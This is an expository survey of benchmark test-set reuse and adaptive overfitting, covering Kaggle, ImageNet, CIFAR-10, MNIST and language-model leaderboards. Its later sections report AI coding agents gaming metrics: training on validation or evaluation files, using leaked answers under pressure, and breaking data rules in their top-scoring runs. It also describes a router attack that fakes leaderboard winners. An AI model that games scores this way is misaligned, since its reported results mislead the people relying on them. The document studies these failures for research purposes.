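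Kaggle may understate the overfitting on ordinary benchmarks for two reasons. Contestants know that the private ranking decides the prizes, so they have good reason to distrust small public gains, while a company that announces a benchmark record usually faces no such final test. The contests in Lemus and Marshall's sample also lasted 82 days on average, whereas researchers may use a benchmark for years.

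### How often the public leader wins

Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because noise alone can reshuffle teams with nearly equal scores. That is sensible in a study of overfitting, but anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard needs to know whether the top model is the best, and either noise or overfitting can put the wrong model first.

Lemus and Marshall report that the public leader won 29 of the 57 contests, or 51%. The winner had ranked second on the public leaderboard in 13 contests and in the top three in 79% of all 57. One winner had ranked 54th.

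Yet the correlation between public and private scores was 0.99. If the noise is similar in both parts, this correlation implies that the noise is typically about a tenth of the overall spread of scores. Good submissions can still be told from poor ones at that noise level, but the gaps between top teams can be much smaller than the noise. *Classifier uncertainty* (Tötsch and Hoffmann, 2021) notes that the accuracies of leading Kaggle teams sometimes differ by less than 0.1 points. If two equally good teams are far ahead of the rest, the public leader will lose on the private test about half the time, even without overfitting.

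A leader can be better than the team it displaced and still lose to a third team, so it doesn't follow that 49% of public records were false. The private ranking is also noisy, so the best team doesn't always win. Tötsch and Hoffmann estimated this noise for a contest on classifying images of cells, with about 15,000 private images. They simulated many leaderboards from plausible true accuracies and found a 93% chance that the winner was truly the best. The order was much less certain from fourth place down. They treated the teams' errors as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty, since all the teams classified the same images.

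Smaller contests can leave much more doubt. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They measured noise as the spread of the differences between public and private scores, and compared it with the winner's lead over the submission at the edge of the top 10%. In five contests the noise was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell on the private part by more than the lead, which they attribute to overfitting. Only two winners had a lead that clearly exceeded the noise. This measure includes the noise of both parts, so it somewhat overstates the noise in the final ranking. But the test is also lenient, because the submission used for comparison may be dozens of places below the winner.

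The public leader lost first place because of overfitting in at least one large contest, which asked 1,785 teams to identify signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. According to *Towards impactful challenges* (2023), the leader had set up a program to submit five slightly altered versions a day, the maximum allowed, in search of a higher public score. The program found a version that scored high on the public data by luck, but the gain did not carry over to the private data. The leader finished seventh by that account, and eighth according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Either place is within the top half of one percent, so the underlying model was still very good.

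Rankings can be almost perfectly stable when there is enough clean data. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (2020) reports that the top 37 places in a contest to predict magnetic properties of molecules were identical on the public and final leaderboards, and attributes this to the large amount of noise-free data.

### Contests since 2019

No published study appears to have repeated Roelofs and colleagues' significance tests on newer contests, but reports on individual contests show that significance similarly depends on test size. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency contest to find hidden triggers in forecasting models. It found that the order of the top five teams was statistically significant, but the differences between sixth and twelfth place were not.

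Scores can drop from the public to the private part of a test without overfitting. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) gives one team's scores in a knee-scan contest with 6,299 teams. The team's first entry fell from 0.735 to 0.713, and a much stronger later one fell from 0.957 to 0.942. The team had received no scores before its first entry, so it could not have tuned that entry to them. More likely, the private part was harder for everyone.

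WattBot 2025, a contest in answering questions from documents, had only 282 test questions, about 186 of them public and 96 private. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a paper on the winning system, reports that the teams in 21st and 20th place on the public leaderboard finished second and third, with gains of 5.5 and 4.4 points. The teams in second and third place on the public leaderboard fell to fourth and ninth. The paper cites these moves as evidence that some methods generalise better than others. But on a test this small, if each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between a public and a private score is over 4 points, so noise could explain most of the movement. The winning system led on both parts, but its final lead was 0.3 points, which is less than one question.

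The public leaderboard was a worse guide in a 2025 contest for AI agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compared each team's best public submission with its score on hidden tasks. In the planning track, the hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than the public scores, though the two still had a correlation of 0.69. In the execution track, the public scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". Choosing each team's best public submission inflates the public scores through the winner's curse, even without any tuning. Because of this bias, and because there were only 20 teams in one track and 13 in the other, the results cannot show how much of the drop came from tuning.

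The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, has some of the heaviest test-set reuse on record. By 2024 its organisers had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. That is about 100 scores per task, compared with about eight per public item in the speech contest. Developers received these scores while they could still act on them, unlike Kaggle's private scores.

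## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: old records on newly collected test sets

Kaggle contests last a few months and end with a sealed test, but the two best-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, had no such final test. CIFAR-10 contains colour images 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, truck and ship. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. Its organisers kept the answers to the official test set private but released a validation set of another 50,000 images with answers, and most papers report their scores on that set. By 2018 researchers had been tuning models on both benchmarks for almost ten years.

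Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar therefore built new test sets for both benchmarks and rescored old models on them.

### Building the new test sets

The creators of CIFAR-10 paid students to pick clear pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its noun and drew new pictures for the same nouns in nearly the same proportions. Otherwise, the new pictures could easily have differed from the old ones. The most common noun behind the aeroplane class, for example, was "stealth bomber". One researcher picked the pictures, as the students had, and another checked the choices. They ran no models on the pictures until the set was complete, then tested 30 existing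 models on its roughly 2,000 pictures.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) raised the number of CIFAR-10 models to 34 and tested 67 models on a new ImageNet test set. The team downloaded about 208,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of almost all the original validation images, and paid crowd workers to mark the ones that showed the right object. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The finished test set had 10,000 images.

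Every model scored lower on the new images. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 points for the neural networks on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet, the best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, a standard neural network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
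| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a standard neural network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Sampling noise cannot explain drops of this size, since the 95% interval for a score on either new test set is only about one point each way. When models were allowed five guesses per image, PNASNet's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best model in the 2013 ImageNet competition scored 89% on that measure, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

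### What the slope shows

Despite the drops, a model's old accuracy predicted its new accuracy very well. When Recht and colleagues plotted one against the other, the models fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

The slope is the number of points gained on the new images for each point gained on the old ones. It was above one, meaning that later models led earlier ones by more on the new images than on the old ones. Adaptive overfitting should push the slope below one, because later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so more of their gains should disappear on new images.

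This is strong evidence that most of the progress was real, but it doesn't rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

The slope also depends on how hard the new images are. If they double every model's error rate, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% on the original test set becomes a rise from 80% to 90% on the new one, which is a slope of two. If overfitting had produced some of the original gain, the slope would be less than two but could still be well above one.

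Recht and colleagues found that a different scale fits the ImageNet data better. It converts each accuracy to the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, which stretches out differences near 100%. On this scale, PNASNet beats AlexNet by 0.79 on the old images and 0.74 on the new ones, so the gain shrank slightly. The decrease isn't necessarily due to overfitting, because it would also occur if the new images varied more in difficulty.

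A second experiment avoids the problem of harder images. Recht and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, a common ImageNet model, five times. Each time they held back a different 50,000 training images as a test set and replaced them with the validation images. With five guesses per image, ResNet-50 scored 92.5% on the usual validation set and about 92.6% on each of the held-back sets, compared with 84.7% on the new images. If years of tuning had inflated the validation score, the model should have done worse on images that nobody had used as a test. Three CIFAR-10 models gave a similar result. The check is imperfect because developers also choose settings that work well on the training images, but it supports the same conclusion as the slope.

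### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test pictures had near-copies in the training set, but these could explain at most one percentage point of the drop. Adjusting a model's settings for the new pictures recovered about half a point. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for models in each set, and on average were slightly more accurate on the new ones.

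This left small differences in how people had selected the images. Recht and colleagues could test this explanation on ImageNet because they knew each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who had marked it as showing the right object. For the main test set, they matched these frequencies to those of the original validation images, which they had mixed into the workers' tasks. They also made two easier test sets from the same pool of photographs. In one, at least 70% of workers had marked each image, and models scored on average only 3.2 points lower than on the original images. The other used the ten most frequently marked images in each class, and models scored on average 2.1 points higher than on the originals. The choice of selection rule therefore moved the average score by about 14 points, as much as the range of scores among neural networks developed after AlexNet.

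*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching was biased. Suppose seven of ten workers mark a Flickr photograph as fitting its label, and the same share mark an ImageNet one. The ImageNet organisers had already removed most unclear photographs, so theirs is probably a good image that scored low by chance. The Flickr pool still contained many poor photographs, so the Flickr image is more likely to have scored high by chance. Matching on these scores therefore tends to pair good images with worse ones, through the same winner's curse that affects the choice of models.

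Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. On average, 85.2% of workers marked an original image and 80.7% marked a new one, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that harder images explained 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could come from other differences between the images or from adaptive overfitting.

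Both groups attribute most of the drop to harder images, though Recht and colleagues put more emphasis on how much accuracy models lose when the data changes slightly. With the correction, test-set reuse probably inflated ImageNet scores by no more than a few points, if the remaining differences between the images did not favour the models. A reader of the 2019 results alone might have concluded that the scores were inflated by more than ten points.

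ImageNet's labels raise a separate doubt about its later records. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, about 20% of the images have several plausible labels, but only one counts as correct in the usual score. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models with corrected labels for the same images. Accuracy on the original labels closely tracked accuracy on the corrected ones among the less accurate half of the models, but less closely among the best models. Some of the later gains may therefore come from learning which of several reasonable labels the original labelling process tended to pick. Such gains would also appear on new images labelled in the same way, even if the models were hardly better at recognising objects.

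### The lost digits and a very different dataset

MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1994, allows a cleaner comparison because the old and new test digits came from the same collection, so nobody had to select new images. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the original image processing by trial and error and reconstructed the missing 50,000.

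Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits. The best model's error rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32%, and that of a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, rose from 2.95% to 3.19%. The nearest-neighbour method has very little to tune, yet its error rate rose by three times as many percentage points, so at least part of the increase probably comes from chance or slightly harder digits. Yadav and Bottou concluded that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than researchers had feared.

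Salaudeen and Hardt used ImageNot to test whether model rankings hold on a very different dataset. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes it as a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. He and Salaudeen trained six well-known model designs from the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that the gains from one design to the next were also similar on the two datasets. Because the models were trained on new images, the result shows that the design ideas were useful beyond ImageNet. But six famous designs are a small sample, and the result provides little evidence about models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

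Hardt argues from results like these that model rankings, rather than scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He limits this claim to the ImageNet era. Language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Rankings last longer than scores partly because researchers compare models on the same images. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 test digits, in which one model makes 200 errors, the other makes 170, and exactly one of the two is right on 50 digits. By a standard correction for repeated testing, the second model's lead would stay significant even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the corrected confidence interval for the first model's error rate is half a percentage point each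 way, too wide to separate the two. The correction assumes that researchers choose all the comparisons in advance, which they don't, so the example illustrates how much using the same images can help but doesn't guarantee that much benefit in practice.

Another explanation is that image models make similar mistakes. The guarantee for Kaggle-style tests counts each model as a separate chance to get a misleading score. But if two models succeed and fail on mostly the same images, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If two models with nearly equal accuracy disagree on 15% of 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is only √(0.15/50,000), or 0.17 percentage points. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania and colleagues found that models were highly similar, and showed both in theory and in experiments that this similarity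 lets a test set be reused more before its scores become misleading.

Two models that agree on 85% of the images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. That is nearly as large as the 17-point improvement from AlexNet to the best model of 2019, measured with five guesses per image. Mania and colleagues say overfitting may become harder as models improve, because better models are also more alike. They leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

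In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt studied how the number of classes affects overfitting. The attack that combines random guesses illustrates why more classes help. If someone guesses labels for 50,000 images at random, the number correct has a standard deviation of about 112 with two classes but only about 7 with 1,000. With more classes, a lucky set of guesses therefore gives the attacker far fewer extra correct answers to exploit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved limits on overfitting for a given number of classes, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much is possible.

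These limits apply to an attacker who knows nothing about the correct labels. A good model has often narrowed an image down to two or three candidate labels, so the remaining choice is more like a task with few classes. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes, and neither shows clearly more overfitting than ImageNet. The number of classes is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the resilience, but similarity between models could explain it on all three benchmarks.

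### How often close rivals changed places

A ranking that holds broadly from AlexNet to PNASNet can still misorder two models with nearly equal scores, and a new record holder usually scores close to the old one. Recht and colleagues' full tables rank every model on both the old and new images. On CIFAR-10, 9 of the 33 pairs of adjacent models in the old ranking (27%) changed order on the new images. On ImageNet, 18 of 66 pairs (also 27%) did.

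Nearly all the changes involved tiny leads. The next table groups the pairs by their lead on the old images, using accuracies rounded to a tenth of a point.

| Lead on the old images | CIFAR-10 pairs that changed order | ImageNet pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points or less | 9 of 19 | 16 of 44 |
| 0.3 points or more | 0 of 14 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 63 pairs of models within 0.2 points of each other, 25 changed order. Two equally good models would change order about half the time, so the old ranking was only a little better than chance for these pairs. Of the 36 pairs with larger leads, only 2 changed order, and neither was more than half a point apart.

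The MNIST results look similar. Among the ten models in Yadav and Bottou's tables, two pairs with adjacent ranks swapped places on the recovered digits. In one pair, VGG-11 had led ResNet-18 by 0.04 percentage points, or four images, on the original test set.

Two models can swap places on a new test set even if the old order was right. The new test sets are smaller than the old ones, so their results are noisier. When two models disagree on 5% of 2,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is half a percentage point. The harder images may also favour some designs over others. The 27% is therefore more likely to overstate than to understate the share of neighbours that the old ranking had in the wrong order. These neighbours also were not successive record holders. Many are variants of one design, and some are years older than the models next to them.

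Whether a lead is tiny depends on the size of the test set. On the old test sets, 0.2 points is roughly one standard error if models disagree on 5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 or 10% of those in ImageNet. The typical record on SWE-bench Verified leads by only about half a standard error, so it belongs with the pairs in the first row.

A gain that looks small on the old test set can also be larger on the new one. Recht and colleagues looked at cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square in each picture. Adding it to one of the best CIFAR-10 networks raised accuracy by just 0.12 points on the old pictures, a gain that could be dismissed as noise, but by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

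In the 2019 tables, the leading CIFAR-10 model was 0.3 points ahead of the runner-up on the old images and 1.6 points ahead on the new ones, so its lead was probably real. On ImageNet, the top four entries were two designs, PNASNet and NASNet, each in two software versions. PNASNet held the top two places on the old images, with 82.9% and 82.7%, against 82.7% and 82.5% for NASNet. On the main new test, all four scored between 72.1% and 72.2%, and both NASNet versions ranked above both PNASNet versions. On the easier new test, which required 70% of workers to agree, PNASNet took the top two places again, by at most 0.3 points. With 10,000 images each, neither new test is large enough to settle which design was better.

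## Reusing a test set on purpose: tuning, attacks and AI research agents

The studies of Kaggle and ImageNet looked for harm after years of ordinary reuse, but nobody had recorded how hard each developer had tuned against the test set. In 2026, three groups deliberately reused test sets under conditions they controlled. Two found little harm from an ordinary search. The third designed an attack that usually put an undeserving model in first place.

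### Choosing settings on the test set

Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Textbooks tell them to compare settings on a validation set and use the test set only for the final score, but many developers don't. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular software library, scores the model on ImageNet's validation images throughout training and keeps the best version. Those images usually serve as the test set.

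To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small synthetic relative of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. On each benchmark they used eight architectures, or model designs. For each architecture they

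1. divided the data at random into training, validation and test sets,
2. drew 30 random combinations of settings and trained a model with each,
3. picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy, and
4. compared the test accuracy of the two picks.

They repeated this 30 times per architecture, with a new split and new settings each time. Both picks come from the same 30 trained models, so any difference between them is due only to how they were picked.

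Picking the model on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage after about three trials on four of the benchmarks and about 13 on CIFAR-10. This is a weak finding. The advantage can never be negative, because the model with the highest test accuracy can't score below the model picked without the test set on that same test. Under Fregonara and colleagues' criterion, even a tiny advantage in four of the 30 runs is enough for significance.

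The size of the advantage is more informative. The ranges below cover the eight architectures on each benchmark. The noise is the standard deviation, across the 30 runs, of the test accuracy of the model chosen on the validation set.

| Benchmark | Test items | Runs with no advantage | Average advantage (points) | Run-to-run noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48% | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
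| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41% | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20% | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| RTE | 509 | 26% | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |
| MRPC | 750 | 13% | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |

When there was no advantage, the reason was nearly always that both methods had picked the same settings, since one combination often scores best on both sets. The average advantage was smaller than the noise in 20 of the 24 architecture–benchmark pairs on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of the 16 on RTE and CoLA.

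The advantage of picking models on the test set also disappeared on new images. On the CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected, models picked on the test set averaged 86.12% and those picked on the validation set averaged 86.16%. The extra points on the original test set were therefore adaptive overfitting, but picking models this way did not make them worse on new images.

Tuning all eight architectures on the test set instead of the validation set barely changed their ranking and never changed the winner. The order was identical on three benchmarks. MRPC and CoLA each had one pair of neighbours swap places, and in both cases the gap between the two was much smaller than the noise.

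This result holds only if every competitor follows the same rule, and a new record holder may not have been tuned in the same way as the model it displaces. Fregonara and colleagues warn that a mixed comparison favours the model tuned on the test set. In their tables, if only the lower-ranked architecture in each pair of neighbours had been tuned on the test set, it would have overtaken the other on average accuracy in 18 of the 35 pairs, and the top-ranked architecture would have changed on three of the five benchmarks. The advantage on CIFAR-10 is about half the noise, which is small for most purposes but, relative to the noise, about as large as the typical record's lead on SWE-bench Verified.

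The experiment also covers only one search at a time, with random settings. A developer who uses each score to decide what to try next could overfit more, and on a real benchmark the effects of many such searches can add up. More trials alone may not make much difference. When Fregonara and colleagues reran one architecture with 100 trials and larger datasets, both methods still picked the same settings in 53% of runs.

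### Why short recipes leave little room for overfitting

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) offer a general explanation for such mild results. A developer may have seen thousands of test scores, but those scores can cause overfitting only if information from them ends up in the final model. That can be much less information than one would expect from the number of scores.

Suppose the recipe for a model can be written in b bits, which amounts to answering b yes-or-no questions. At most 2^b different recipes of that length exist, and someone could in principle have listed them all before the test set was collected. The guarantee for models chosen in advance then applies to the whole list. With 95% confidence, every model on it has a test score within

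√((b ln 2 + ln 40)/(2n))

of its true average, where n is the number of test items. The developer's final model is on the list too, whatever path led to it. The possible error therefore depends on the length of the recipe and not on how many scores the developer saw.

The length of a recipe depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. This expert knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since. The recipe can include "momentum 0.9" without explanation, because momentum is an old technique. But it has to spell out batch normalisation, a later invention that may have become popular because it raised scores on this test set.

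Arora and Zhang needed 426 bits to describe ResNet-152 to a reader who knew AlexNet. The network's measured error on ImageNet was 4.49% with five guesses per image, and a refined version of the bound puts its true error at no more than 7.39%. For a reader who did not know AlexNet, the description took 729 bits and the bound rose to 8.49%. These bounds rule out disastrous overfitting, but they are far too loose to show whether one leading model is better than another.

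### Testing the explanation with AI agents

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can start again with no memory of its earlier work with a validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the description-length explanation directly. Their agents, all instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus, had three roles. An explorer repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model, and received its score on a hidden validation set. A compressor then read the explorer's notes and summarised the winning strategy in a very short prompt. Finally, a reproducer had to train a model using only that prompt and the training data.

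The experiment covered eight datasets, ranging from census records and film reviews to ImageNet and a small language model. Some explorers ran for several hundred rounds. On all eight datasets, the explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout set that no agent could query.

Bertran and colleagues tested the strategy behind each of the explorers' 41 successive best models. With prompts of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), the reproducers matched the explorers in 38 cases. The three exceptions were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A blank prompt gave results close to those of the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts did transmit what the search had found. In one example, the explorer developed a language model with about 30 non-standard choices. Compressing its recipe to 16 tokens did not reduce performance, but compressing it to 8 made the results much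 worse.

The formal bound adds little to this evidence. It treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt allows an error of about 6 points on 50,000 validation items and about 20 points on 5,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because the compressor would write only a tiny fraction of those strings. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

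Their definition of a match was also generous. A reproducer passed if its result was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, which is 4.7 points at 94% accuracy. On the film reviews, reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1%, and an explorer in another part of the study finished at 94.3%, so even a blank prompt would have counted as a match there. The experiment is good evidence that the large gains were real, but it cannot show whether a one-point gain was real.

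Claude also doesn't fit the role of Rip van Winkle well, because its training data probably includes years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Given a short prompt that names a technique, Claude could use knowledge that earlier researchers gained by tuning on the same images. Bertran and colleagues say that their results do not fully resolve this concern, and that datasets newer than the model would allow a more direct test.

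In another experiment, the explorer received one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating only whether the new model had beaten the previous best. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which displays the new score after a clear improvement. On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores. Most useful changes were apparently large enough that their exact size didn't matter.

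One-bit feedback also gives a much tighter guarantee. With a limit of 50 attempts, the first seven improvements can fall in about 14 million ways, so the explorer has received at most about 24 bits of information by the seventh. On the five classification tasks, the resulting 95% intervals ranged from ±0.6 to ±2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

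*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on Kaggle tasks, supports the benign reading. Earlier research had found that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. This looked like overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave their agents one fixed data split, hid the answers, and reserved part of the data for choosing the final submission. With these changes, the agents' average percentile rank kept rising with longer searches, from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. The researchers concluded that the earlier problem was noisy evaluation, not memorised data.

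### When agents exploit the data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them their sole objective was to maximize the validation score. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 pictures for CIFAR-10, and added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation examples.

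At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the explorer's validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the validation result at each of those 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, which were false alarms.

This shows that a result can fail the reproduction test when it should, but this was an easy case. The reproducers had no validation examples to train on, so they could hardly have repeated a gain that came from training on them. Training on the answers is also closer to contamination than to the gradual tuning that might affect an ordinary leaderboard, and a developer who gained half a point by trial and error would pass the same test.

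Agents can also misuse data under less extreme conditions. In a pilot for *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), simulated users repeatedly pressed coding agents to raise a score on a file that contained the correct answers. All 10 runs ended with a public score of 100%, while accuracy on hidden data averaged about 81%. In the larger study that followed, an explicit instruction not to use the public answers mostly stopped agents from doing so, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results*.

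*Identical Runs, Different Results* found rule-breaking even without such pressure. Its agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, most of them by training on a file meant for evaluation. The hidden test flights were never exposed, so the scores accurately measured the models' performance, but those models should have been disqualified. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, so anyone who ran the agents many times and kept the top result would have selected a run that broke the rules.

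In a small experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the run with the best score on the optimised data was not the best on held-out data, even though the agents knew that a held-out set existed. Two kinds of agent developed programs for a task on Quran recitation data. Among the five runs, the one with the lowest error on the optimised data, 0.0075, had an error of 0.087 on the held-out data. Another run had a higher error on the optimised data, 0.044, but a slightly lower error on the held-out data, 0.080. In a third run, the error rose from 0.045 on the optimised data to 0.588 on the held-out data. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

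### Leaderboards with many criteria

All the searches described so far optimized a single score. Many leaderboards for language models now report separate results for coding, reasoning and other tasks, and let readers decide which matter most. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that reporting separate results in this way can make a test set much less safe to reuse.

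The Ladder protects a single score because clear improvements are rare. With several criteria, many more models can hold a record, depending on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 10% on translation, a second scores 60% on both, and a third scores 10% on coding and 90% on translation. The first leads on coding, the third leads on translation, and the second leads if the two tasks count equally.

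Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can take the lead one after another, each by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. At a suitable fixed margin, this number grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A leaderboard that tracks the best score for every weighting may therefore have to reveal something about almost every submission. Each reply from the leaderboard partly reflects chance matches between that model's answers and the test items, and an attacker can combine these replies as on an ordinary leaderboard.

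Their theorem concerns the test size needed to keep the best score accurate, at a fixed error and confidence, for k submissions and any weighting:

- With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log k.
- Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the required size grows in proportion to √k.

When the number of submissions rises from 10,000 to a million, log k grows by half, while √k grows tenfold. The √k rate is the same as for a leaderboard that has to report every model's score accurately, so reporting only improvements no longer gives any protection. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and only names the approximate winner for each weighting.

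These are worst-case results, and they depend on which weightings readers can choose. If readers can rank models by only one criterion at a time, the √k rate applies only once there are roughly as many criteria as submissions. Allouah and Duchi also propose a Frontier Ladder, which updates its records only if a model clearly improves on them under some weighting, and adds random noise to what it releases. It protects the test set best when few models can become leaders in this way.

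### An attack on real benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four language model benchmarks to test whether the weakness matters at realistic sizes. They created thousands of routers, rules that send each question at random to one of two existing models, so no router could be expected to have real skill at choosing between them.

The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's score only if it set a new overall record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote into one final router, much as in Blum and Hardt's original attack.

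In each of 250 trials, Allouah and Duchi split the questions into a reused part, which produced the feedback, and a held-out part. They counted the final router as a false winner if it ranked first among the real models on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
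| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, its average rank on those questions was between fifth and sixth, so the attack had placed a good system several places too high.

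The effect of the extra feedback is clearest on HELM Lite. In a typical trial, the multi-criteria attacker saw the results of about 13,000 routers, while the single-score attacker almost never saw any. The single-score attack did best on LiveBench, probably because the reused part had only 204 questions and one of the two models already led the benchmark, so the router needed only a little luck to come first.

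Requiring a router to improve on earlier submissions by more than half a point cut the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with several criteria.

### What separates a search from an attack

Description length can explain why the three experiments had different results. Choosing one of 30 settings takes less than 5 bits from the test set. A 32-token prompt holds at most about 530 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the explorers with one-bit feedback did well with no more than about 24 bits. The attacker's final router can depend on a separate yes-or-no decision for each of more than 32,000 random routers, and it has no short description. The attack works because it stores thousands of small chance patterns in the test set, whereas an ordinary search mostly keeps a few choices with large effects.

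Using few bits does not guarantee a true record, however. A company that privately tests 100 versions and publishes the best one uses less than 7 bits, but the winner's curse can exceed a typical record's narrow lead. Short recipes protect the long-run trend and the broad ranking much better than they protect the order of two nearly equal models.

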